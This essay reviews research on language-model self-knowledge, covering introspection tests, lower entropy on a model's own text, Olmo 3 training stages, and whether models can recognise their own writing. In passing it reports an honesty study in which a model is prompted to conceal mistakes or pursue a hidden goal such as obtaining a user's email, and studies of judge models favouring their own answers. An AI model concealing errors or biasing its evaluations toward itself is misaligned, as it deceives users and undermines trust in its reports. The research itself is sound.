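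An experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) has this ambiguity. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions, each paired with a response whose first or second word was a label picked at random from a set of 50. The model got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although it wasn't trained on questions of this kind. The paper presents this as introspection that emerges without explicit training. But the test allowed the model to output only the 50 labels, so a model that had merely associated each question with its label would also have done well. Whatever this ability is, it didn't come from text the model wrote, since the labels were random.

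Ordinary training rewards good answers, whether or not the model can describe itself accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that nothing in training selects for accurate self-models. That may be slightly too strong, because if training deducted a point for a wrong answer but not for "I don't know", a model would benefit from knowing which questions it tends to get wrong. But this scoring would give it no reason to learn what its writing looks like or how it differs from other models.

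*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) finds that even capable models make measurable errors in modelling themselves, and uses reinforcement learning on purpose-built examples to reduce those errors. This fits the idea that ordinary training teaches self-knowledge poorly, though it doesn't show that it teaches none.

The closed-loop argument gives good reason to expect models to distinguish between sources of text, sometimes including themselves, but much less reason to expect them to describe themselves accurately.

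### Controls for data artifacts

A data artifact is an apparent sign of self-knowledge that really comes from the content or style of the training text. Researchers have four main ways to check for one:

| Control | Invented example | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give an outside predictor the same evidence | A model predicts 70% of its own answers, and so does a second model trained on records of those answers. | The records contain all the information that the model used. |
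| Ask the same question about AI assistants in general | A model reports that it avoids gambles, and gives the same answer about "a typical AI assistant". | The model is relying on general knowledge about AI. |
| Substitute another model's text | A model claims to have written its own poem, but also a rival's equally polished one. | The model is responding to polish. |
| Compare checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training) | A model picks out its own paragraph 64% of the time both before and after reinforcement learning. | The ability came from an earlier stage. |

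Each of these can mislead. The outside predictor might do worse only because it is a weaker model. Even if the two models are equally capable, the one predicting itself has an advantage in the Canberra example because it can produce the answer and inspect it. Some researchers would count this as privileged access, but it doesn't require a stored description of the model's habits.

*Strangers to Themselves* uses a numerical version of the question about AI assistants in general. Models' rates of agreement with various statements correlate strongly, so a model can estimate its own rate fairly well from what is typical. The paper therefore also has the model estimate the gap between its rate and the average of a pool of other models. For example, if a typical model answers yes 60 times out of 100 and this one answers yes 72 times, the correct gap is +12. A model using only the typical rate would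 estimate its own rate as 60, which might look decent, but it would have to estimate the gap as 0. These gaps barely correlate across models, so information about other models doesn't help much in estimating them.

Researchers also need to swap text in both directions, so that each model reads the other's. G. and Lindsey had five models read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured how uncertain each model was as it read. If they had tested only Llama and found it least uncertain about its own answers, the reason might have been that Llama's text is easy for every model to predict. That explanation fails if every model is least uncertain about its own text.

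The main problem with comparing checkpoints is that later ones tend to be better at many things, including understanding the question. In one comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the average benchmark score of Olmo's 7-billion-parameter Think model rose from 70.1 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO and 74.1 after RLVR. A better score on a self-knowledge test could be part of the same general improvement. Asking the checkpoints equally difficult questions about a different model would help to distinguish general improvement from a gain in self-knowledge.

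### Varying only the author

These controls can show that a model has specific information about itself and roughly when it acquired that information. Testing whether it matters that the model wrote its own training text would require an experiment that varies the author and keeps everything else the same.

Researchers could start with two models, M and N, of similar ability. They would give both models the same prompts, check the answers with the same program, and keep equal numbers of correct answers of similar length from each. They would then train one copy of M on M's answers and another on N's, using the same method and number of steps, and test both copies on abilities such as self-recognition and self-prediction. The recognition test needs fresh text from each copy, because the copy trained on N's answers will now write more like N.

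If the copy trained on M's answers does better, those answers might still just be better training material. To rule this out, do the same with two copies of N. Let $S_{MN}$ be the score of model M after training on N's text. The effect of authorship is then

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{MM} - S_{MN}) + (S_{NN} - S_{NM})\big]$$

Suppose M scores 66% after training on its own text and 60% after training on N's, while N scores 58% after training on its own text and 64% after training on M's. Then $E$ = ½(6 − 6) = 0, because M's text raises both models' scores by 6 percentage points more than N's text does. If N's two scores were swapped, $E$ would be 6 percentage points.

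Even then, models usually assign higher probability to their own text, so they learn less from each example of it, and the copies trained on text from other sources will change more. A careful experiment would therefore also compare copies that had changed by the same amount, even if that took different numbers of training steps.

No one appears to have published the full experiment. The closest is probably a 2026 study of honesty by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in which a model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then learns to reply truthfully when the user asks whether it lied. The researchers built two training sets for GPT-4.1, each with 1,188 examples based on the same 594 multiple-choice questions. In one set, the wrong answers were mistakes GPT-4.1 had made when it tried each question ten times. In the other, they were options it had never chosen.

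Training a model on its own mistakes was less effective than training it on foreign mistakes, meaning ones it hadn't made itself. In one test, researchers prompted the model to argue for an answer they supplied and to conceal any mistake. The model trained on foreign mistakes later said its answer was false 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as without training. The gap between the two models was even larger in conversations where the model had a hidden goal, such as getting a user's email address.

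However, training on mistakes that weren't its own made the model much less accurate. In a version with free-form answers, it then gave wrong answers to 48% of a set of questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer. The figure was 11% after training on its own mistakes and 9% without either kind of training.

Learning to "confess" its own mistakes may have failed to teach GPT-4.1 to be honest because it believed them. To test this, Chaurasia and colleagues compared wrong answers it gave rarely (13% of the time on average) with ones it gave often (65%). The frequency made almost no difference. The model trained on its own mistakes later rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other model, while both rejected 89% of foreign ones. This may be because it had more practice rejecting answers that seemed plausible to it, rather than because it recognized its own answers.

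The study used one model and mostly one random seed, and it measured honesty rather than self-knowledge. In the multiple-choice version, the "author" only picks an option, which leaves little room for a recognisable style. The study is still a reason to doubt that a model's own text is automatically better for teaching that model to report on itself.

### Who wrote Olmo 3's training data

Without the full experiment, Olmo 3 is probably the best available substitute, because its checkpoints and data are public. If a model needs its own text to learn about itself, signs of self-knowledge should appear only when that text enters the training. The main sources for the two kinds of Olmo 3 assistant are:

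| Stage | Think (reasons at length first) | Instruct (answers directly) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Many answers from GPT-4.1, and tool-use examples from several GPT models |
| DPO | Preferred answers from Qwen3 32B, rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B | The same two Qwen models with reasoning turned off, some GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 pairs, and pairs that a GPT judge chose from a pool of models |
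| RLVR | Olmo's own attempts | Olmo's own attempts |

QwQ-32B wrote most of the maths, coding and precise instruction-following answers in the Think model's SFT data, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the chat and safety answers. The Instruct model starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so it has also learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. RLVR is the only stage in which either the Think or the Instruct model clearly trains on its own attempts.

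The boundaries aren't exact. Before post-training, the base model had already been trained on some reasoning traces and instruction data, as well as exercises written by Olmo 2, an earlier model from the same team. Those exercises aren't self-generated, because Olmo 2 is a relative of Olmo 3 rather than an earlier copy of it. During RLVR, Qwen3 32B grades the chat responses, so other models still affect which answers succeed.

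Some information about Olmo also enters the training indirectly. Before RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the team had it try each problem eight times and dropped those it solved more than five times. The choice of remaining problems therefore depends on how often this model solved them, but the training data doesn't include those counts as labels. For DPO, the team removed claims to be another company's model from the preferred answers but left the rejected ones unfiltered. If a rejected answer includes "I am Qwen", DPO could teach Olmo to avoid that claim.

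Two studies have compared Olmo's 32-billion-parameter checkpoints. G. and Lindsey found a sign of self-recognition in the SFT checkpoint. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the model gains the ability to notice when researchers insert a concept into its activations at the DPO stage. Both abilities appear before Olmo trains on its own attempts, so they don't seem to require it. That training might still strengthen them or produce others.

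It is harder to tell what caused them, because the stages also differ in their prompts, training methods and order. The method alone can have a large effect. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the preferred answers from Qwen3 32B, a development model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which paired the same kind of answers with worse ones, raised it to 72.9. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares methods by fine-tuning the SFT checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs, but it doesn't vary who wrote the pairs.

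Another set of Olmo models, called RL-Zero, could help show whether a model can learn to recognise its own text just by training on its own attempts, without ever learning to imitate an assistant. The team made these models by applying RLVR directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, without SFT or DPO. Researchers could compare the maths version with the SFT checkpoint, which started from the same base but learned from other models' answers. The comparison would be far from exact, since the maths version used only about 13,300 prompts and learned from rewards rather than by imitation.

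## Lower uncertainty when a model reads its own text

Large post-trained models tend to be less uncertain about the next token when they read their own answer to a question than when they read another model's answer to it. G. and Lindsey treat this as implicit recognition, because nobody asks the model who wrote the text. They also tested Olmo 3 before and after it trained on its own attempts, so their results are evidence about whether a model needs such training to recognise its own text.

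Researchers measure a model's uncertainty by giving it a finished text and recording its output entropy at each position. A model can have low entropy on a text that it predicts badly. If it gives "Paris" 99% and "London" 1%, and the next word is "London", its entropy is 0.06 nats but its surprise is 4.6 nats.

### Chat replies and web pages

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, showed the most striking difference, with a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. An entropy of 0.02 nats is roughly what a model has when it gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3%, while 1.74 nats is equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens.

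This comparison can't show how much authorship matters, because only the replies were in a chat format and a chatbot's explanation is a different kind of text from a random web page. G. and Lindsey also simulated conversations in which a small Qwen model played the user. All five post-trained models they tested had lower entropy on the assistant's turns than on the user's, but those turns differed in role as well as author, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of authorship either.

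### Answers to the same 20 questions

A better comparison keeps the questions and the format the same. Llama read answers to 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", from itself and from four other post-trained models (Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B). Each answer appeared as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn and as plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. Its entropy on other models' answers was also lower when they appeared in the assistant's turn, so authorship and format each have an effect.

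The other four models also read all the answers, and each of the five had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the result isn't specific to Llama's text.

The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on these answers regardless of their source. But it hadn't written any of them, because "Llama's own answers" came from the post-trained version. This control shows that the gap depends on post-training, but only the Olmo 3 experiment tests how a base model reads its own text.

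G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with 11 models of different sizes. At about 2 billion parameters, the models had roughly the same entropy on their own answers as on other models' answers, or slightly higher. Larger models had lower entropy on their own answers, and the gap grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. The difference between chat replies and web pages was much larger, at 1.72 nats, though that figure compares medians and the others compare averages.

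The trend with size is less certain than it looks. The 2-billion-parameter models read their own answers and answers from the same five large models, all at least 13 times their size. If fluent answers are easier to predict, this comparison could have hidden an advantage for the small models' own text. Comparing small models with each other would avoid this problem. The size classes also contain different model families, and G. and Lindsey don't report the sampling temperature for the 20 answers. A low temperature would make each answer easier to predict for the model that wrote it.

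### The effect at each stage of Olmo 3's training

G. and Lindsey had each checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 read its own answers and those of the same five models:

| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |
| After SFT | Lower entropy on its own text | Higher entropy on its own text |
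| After DPO | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After RLVR | Slightly larger gap | Larger gap, with more of an increase than in the assistant's turn |

The effect is already present before RLVR, which only strengthens it. Other models wrote nearly all of the SFT and DPO answers, so this counts against the simple hypothesis that a model has to train on its own text to recognise it.

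However, the five comparison models don't include QwQ-32B or the other models that wrote Olmo's training answers. After SFT, Olmo writes somewhat like these teachers, so it might have equally low entropy on their text. If so, the low entropy would be a response to a style Olmo was trained on, regardless of who wrote the text. Measuring the SFT checkpoint's entropy on QwQ-32B's answers to the same 20 questions would help settle this.

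Why would training on other models' text have this effect at all? G. and Lindsey suggest a cascade:

1. Post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn.
2. Because it is more confident, the tokens it writes there are less surprising to it.
3. Less surprising input makes its next predictions more confident still, through a mechanism that base models already have.
4. The next tokens are then even less surprising, and so on.

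They offer this as one possibility and say they don't have a complete account. They also caution that on-policy reinforcement learning could produce a different kind of recognition. Results from Olmo's RLVR stage can't rule that out, because that stage started from a model that already showed the effect.

Olmo's RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, could help distinguish two explanations for a model's advantage on its own text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the Think model, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4%, while RLVR restored 4%. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of it on average. They should therefore show little advantage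 on their own text if the cascade starts with a narrowing of the model's answers, but a clear one if training on its own attempts is what matters. The paper didn't measure the models' uncertainty on text by different authors, so these predictions remain untested.

Which training stage has the larger effect may also be specific to this model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) tracked how many plausible next tokens the earlier OLMo 2 models had while writing stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. These figures measure overall confidence rather than the gap between a model's own text and other text, but they are a reason not to generalise from one 32-billion-parameter model.

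### How surprise changes uncertainty

G. and Lindsey tested the third step of the cascade directly. They took a fixed context and recorded the model's entropy, $H$. Then they added a single token, whose surprise was $S$, and recorded the entropy of the next prediction, $H'$. They did this with 20 tokens per context, from the model's top choice down to much less likely ones. The results roughly followed a straight line:

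$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, or how much more surprising the token was than expected. The slope $a$ measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and the intercept $\beta$ is the change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

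The slope was similar in all three conditions that G. and Lindsey tested. The intercept was near zero when either the base or the post-trained Llama read web text, but strongly negative when the post-trained model began a chat reply. In a chat, then, the model tends to become more certain even when the added token is at least as surprising as predicted.

Suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so $H$ is 0.61 nats. The values $a$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0 for web text and $\beta$ = −0.3 for chat are made up for illustration.

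| Added token | Surprise $S$ | Relative excess | $H'$ for web text | $H'$ for chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier one | 0.36 | −0.42 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| The less likely one | 1.20 | +0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Average if the model chooses (70% and 30%) | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Average if another writer chooses (50% and 50%) | 0.78 | +0.28 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

When the model samples from its own probabilities, its average surprise equals its entropy by definition, so the average excess is zero. Its uncertainty then stays at 0.61 nats on average if the intercept is zero. With the chat intercept, it falls by 30% per token and would reach about 0.10 nats after five tokens. The other writer picks the less likely token more often than the model predicts, which leaves the model more uncertain. A model can therefore be less uncertain on its own text than on other text because of surprise alone,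 without representing who the author is.

For the chat intercept, the added token was always the first token of a reply to one of the 20 questions, whereas the web measurements used 50 passages of ordinary text. The first word of an answer may narrow down what follows more than a typical word in the middle of a passage does, so part of the negative intercept could come from the token's position rather than the chat format.

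#### Longer texts

The relation also implies that, over longer texts, a base model with an intercept near zero should stay about equally uncertain when it samples from its own probabilities and become more certain when it samples at low temperatures. G. and Lindsey found this pattern when the base version of Llama continued web pages, with 20 continuations per temperature.

Two larger studies seem to disagree. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, collected 5,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens in each setting and found that base models become more uncertain as they write. They attribute this to accumulating errors, where a model that produces a rare token then has to continue from an unfamiliar context. Yang and colleagues found that uncertainty usually falls as the text gets longer, in both base and post-trained models.

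The sampling methods probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of the probability, so the text was less surprising than the models' full probabilities implied. Cao and colleagues used no such cutoff. Yang and colleagues also replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens. The model's uncertainty jumped, then fell as it continued writing. This fits the surprise relation, although random tokens are a much harsher change than text by another competent author.

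#### Steering the model's activations

To check whether surprise causes the change, G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) by how surprising the latest token was, and averaged each group. They then "steered" the model by shifting its activations toward one of these averages. Output entropy rose when they steered toward a high-surprise average and fell when they steered toward a low-surprise one.

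The activations also contain information about the model's own entropy, but steering with it had almost no effect. Across target values from 0 to 0.93 nats, output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. The model apparently uses its record of surprise much more than this record of its own uncertainty, but the two tests used different layers and steering strengths, so the comparison isn't exact.

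Surprise may not be the whole explanation. In another test, Llama processed conversations in the same chat format, with the assistant's turns written either by Llama or by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The directions that encoded surprise and entropy in Llama's activations when it read its own text were nearly unrelated to those when it read Qwen's. This could mean that Llama tracks whether it is reading its own text, but it might also be responding to the lower quality of a much smaller model's writing. G. and Lindsey leave open how the model distinguishes its own text.

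### A model's own words in the wrong place

Another experiment separates writing a text from assigning it high probability. When asked to "think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the post-trained Llama chose from far fewer topics across 50 replies than the base model did. G. and Lindsey interpret this as a sign that the model commits to a topic before the first word of its reply.

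They then asked Llama to describe haggis and kept the opening words of its reply, "Haggis is". They placed these words at the start of a reply to either the same request or the open question about food. Llama's uncertainty over the text that followed was higher after the open question, and this held for all eight topics they tried. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a food narrows down an open question.

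Llama had written the words itself in both cases. Its uncertainty therefore depended on whether the words fitted the reply it was about to give, and having written them was not enough to keep it low. (Whether a model can report that someone inserted words into its reply is a separate question, which comes up in the next section.)

### The perplexity account of self-preference

These results may only show that models find their own text easy to predict. Researchers have proposed the same explanation for self-preference, the tendency of models to overrate their own answers when they act as judges. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) studied self-preference using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred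 the other model's.

Wataoka and colleagues then measured perplexity, $e$ raised to the average surprise per token, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. All six models for which they could calculate it had lower perplexity on their own answers. Most of them also favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, having written one of the answers made little difference to the model's judgement once the difference in perplexity was the same. On this account, models favour their own answers because they prefer familiar text, and their own text is the most familiar to them.

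Perplexities weren't available for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. Newer results also suggest that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether programs passed particular tests, where running the program gives the true answer. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48. On medical conversations it was only 1.03.

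The ratio of 1.48 could still partly reflect perplexity, because a judge's own outputs may be the most predictable within that quarter. Pombal and colleagues also found a ratio of 1.88 for programs the judge identified as its own, compared with 0.72 for those it didn't. This difference suggests recognition, though a judge may also be more likely to claim a program it thinks is correct.

### Does familiarity explain the entropy gap?

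The simplest familiarity explanation for the entropy gap is that any model is less uncertain about its own text just because it wrote it. This explanation fails because the Olmo 3 base model doesn't have lower entropy on its own answers. Cao and colleagues also found that base models become more uncertain over their own output, which counts against it too.

A modified version of this explanation fits better. Pretraining pushes a base model's entropy on human text toward its average surprise on that text, because a mismatch between them would raise its loss. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers a model's entropy while making it worse at predicting human text, and that the largest tuned models are overconfident. For such a model, the average surprise of other authors' text will exceed its entropy. By the relation above, those surprises make the model more uncertain, and its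 own text contains fewer of them. This would produce the gap that G. and Lindsey observed after post-training but not before, even if the model doesn't represent itself as the author. Nobody seems to have tested this combined explanation directly.

Yang and colleagues provide some support for this. They let the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of each answer, but had a small post-trained model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, sharply reduced the base model's uncertainty. Another model had written those words, so the base model seems to have been responding to the assistant style.

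Style in general can't fully explain the effect either. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to act as a pirate, or as a scientist, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect persists even when all the models leave their usual assistant voice and adopt the same character.

They also had the post-trained Llama write in eight different personas and read each text in each persona. The model's entropy was lower when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. A mismatch between personas should make no difference if Llama were only recognising text from its own network. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) adds that when the default assistant reads text in another persona, its surprisal starts high and falls as it sees more of the text, as expected if the model is adjusting its predictions to an unfamiliar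 voice.

These results are consistent with a model responding to how closely a text matches what it would write under its current instructions. What it would write is specific to that model, so the effect goes beyond recognising chatbot text in general. But the comparison requires only the next-token probabilities the model already computes, not a separate belief about who wrote the text.

G. reports that the post-trained Llama correctly denies having written memorised passages such as the Declaration of Independence. These passages also have low entropy, so its answers about authorship must depend on something else as well.

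## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Researchers also test self-recognition more directly, by asking a model whether it wrote a text. They either give it two texts and have it pick its own (a paired test) or give it one text and have it answer yes or no (an individual test). Studies have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they score the answers differently and partly because a model can often pick its own text without recognising it.

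Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then tested whether each model could recognise its own summaries. When shown one of its own summaries alongside one by another of the models or a person, GPT-4 picked its own 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely claimed any summary, including its own. In the paired tests, swapping the order of the two summaries changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the team averaged the results over both orders.

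They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, labeled to show which summary the model had written. After this training, both models scored over 90% on new articles. With these labels, the training data is about the model itself, and a fairly small amount was enough to teach each model to recognize its own summaries.

### Recognising a text or preferring it

The better a fine-tuned model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them when judging quality. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, though they note that a correlation can't prove this. In one test, they told the models who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. So a model's belief about who wrote a text can affect its judgement, at least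 when someone has told it who the author is.

Conversely, a model could claim a text as its own because it considers that text better. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write "security questions" whose answers were supposed to help a model identify itself. One question required inventing an entity with three unique powers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answers.

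When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score 50%, so GPT-3.5 seems to have distinguished them and picked the better one as its own. The pattern was similar when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred. Models also did no better on questions they had written themselves. Accuracy exceeded 90% on some questions, often because a model's answer had an unusual opening, a refusal or distinctive formatting.

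*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in newer models. Depending on the kind of text, differences in how often models preferred their own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they recognised it in paired tests.

Quality may not fully explain the results, though. St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, to estimate how well each model would do against an equally rated opponent. In one version of the paired test, 21 of 23 estimates were above 50%, 17 of them with the whole 95% confidence interval above 50%. This could be recognition, but a model that rates its own style higher than voters do would also score above 50%.

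### Does the ability come from a model's own outputs?

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) compared the chat model Llama3-8b-Instruct with its base version. The chat model used length as a cue, since its texts were usually longer than human texts. After they trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it mostly lost the ability to tell them from other chatbots' texts. Its choices were only weakly related to perplexity, although perplexity would have been a useful clue.

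In individual tests against human text, the chat model scored 57.2%, 61.0%, 52.3% and 65.8% on four datasets, and all but the 52.3% differed significantly from chance. The base model, tested on its own text, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model was "likely using its experience with its own outputs", gained during post-training.

Their best evidence for this comes from text length. When the texts weren't trimmed, the base model wrongly treated greater length as a sign that someone else had written the text, while the chat model correctly treated it as a sign of its own writing. The chat model had apparently learned during post-training what kind of text it writes.

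But it could have learned this from other authors' example answers, if those were also long. Ackerman and Panickssery presume that post-training exposed the model to its own outputs, and they don't compare it with a model that learned only from other sources. The base model's failure doesn't show that self-generated data was responsible either, because post-training also teaches a model to answer questions as an assistant. The difficulty with other chatbots' texts would be expected if the chat model had mainly learned what assistants sound like. Running these tests on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR would give more direct evidence.

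#### A vector for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery also examined the chat model's activations. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had attributed correctly and calculated the average difference between its activations for its own texts and for human ones. They could then add the resulting vector to the model's activations or remove it from them.

Adding the vector in layers 14 to 16 made the model claim it had written nearly every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing nearly all of them. For example, the model normally attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the vector added it claimed the report as its own. Removing the vector entirely reduced its claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model seems to use this information even without steering. The vector also worked when the researchers added it only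 to the words of a text and not to the answer. In paired tests, this could change which text the model picked.

The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those that pointed most strongly the other way were unpleasant or technical. In the base model, too, the vector was more active on model-written text than on human text, but this was unrelated to the base model's answers. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing sensitivity to style with claims of authorship, which could happen without training the model on text it wrote.

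### How scoring changes the result

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 30% after each of its own texts and 20% after each text by someone else. Its actual answer is always "no", because "no" is always more likely. Four ways of scoring an individual test then give very different results:

| Scoring method | Score | Score for a model with no ability |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether "yes" is more likely after the model's own text, as Ackerman and Panickssery do | 100% | 50% |
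| Divide the "yes" probability for its own text by the sum of the two, as Panickssery and colleagues do | 60% | 50% |
| Average its accuracy on its own texts and on other texts ("balanced accuracy") | 50% | 50% |
| Count all correct answers when one text in ten is its own | 90% | 90% if it always answers "no" |

*Know Thyself?* uses the last method. It tested ten models on two sets of 1,000 texts, each set containing 100 texts from each model. Average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500 words, both below the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no".

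But that comparison could hide a real ability. A model that said "yes" to 60% of its own texts and 20% of the others would have some ability to recognise its writing. Its accuracy would be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%, which is below 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 70%.

A second task in *Know Thyself?* gives stronger evidence of failure. The models had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten models, and they were right only 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models wrote only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the ten models often associated good writing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

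But this task also requires a model to know its own name. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" couldn't be a real model because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. In the yes/no task, GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. Whether a model says "yes" depends partly on rules like this. *Know Thyself?* acknowledges that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship.

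Accuracy also depends on how the texts are presented. St. Amand and colleagues found that models usually did better in paired tests than in individual ones. They also did better when the texts were part of the user's message than when they appeared as earlier assistant turns, perhaps because the chat format already marks assistant turns as the model's own. Fine-tuning three models on labelled examples in one format generally improved their accuracy in the others. This training also made the models prefer their own text more often, by a median of 25 percentage points in paired tests.

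### Length and documentation in code

Researchers can change the style of computer code without changing what the program does, which makes it easier to check what a model is responding to. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had GPT-5 and four other models solve Python problems and then identify their own solutions. GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time, but always choosing the longer solution would have been right 97.5% of the time.

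Claude Haiku 4.5 identified its own code 83.9% of the time when the alternative was DeepSeek-V3's, but only 31.5% of the time when it was GPT-5's. Across 14 such pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. Most of the models seem to have chosen whichever code was longer and better documented.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments and other documentation, standardised the formatting and replaced local variable names with generic ones. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell to 45.2%. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples could still identify the author of the altered code in 93.9% of these pairs, so the code still contained evidence that GPT-5 didn't use.

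In individual tests, the five models' balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%. GPT-5 didn't answer "yes" for any of 1,668 solutions. Four of the five models were small, fast or older, and stronger models might do better.

A model can also notice a difference in style but draw the wrong conclusion from it. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to say which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 had written, it was right only 7.8% of the time. It usually chose the documented solution, which would have been a sensible guess for Claude Haiku 4.5, but Opus almost never documented its code in this experiment. A model could make the same mistake about itself if it had an outdated or generic idea of how it writes.

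Some researchers look for recognition in a model's activations instead of its answers. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used labelled texts to find activation patterns that distinguish a model's own writing. They classified each new text by these patterns, then edited the activations to produce the matching answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in individual tests from 39.4% to 83.25%. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also trains classifiers on activations and reports that they work about equally well in most layers after the first.

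These results show that the activations contain information about authorship. That isn't very surprising, since the activations represent the text and the text contains that information. Zhou and colleagues' labels determine which pattern means "mine", so the improvement doesn't show that Qwen already associated that pattern with itself.

### Which texts the Assistant persona claims

The explicit tests by G. used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model with the strongest entropy effect in the previous section. It gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence summaries of news articles, and near zero for human summaries.

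But Llama claimed summaries by its base version about as confidently as its own, along with off-policy summaries in the style of an assistant. It also stopped claiming its own summaries when they came from very high sampling temperatures, which make the text erratic. Llama therefore seems to be judging whether a text is something the Assistant could plausibly have written. This is useful for telling its summaries from human ones, but it isn't knowledge of which system produced the text. (There were only about 30 summaries of each kind.)

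G. then instructed Llama to adopt 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each persona summarised 30 articles. Llama then read all the summaries as each of the 22 personas and as the default Assistant, and answered whether it had written them. Some of the results were strikingly lopsided:

| Persona reading | Persona that wrote the text | Average probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
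| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
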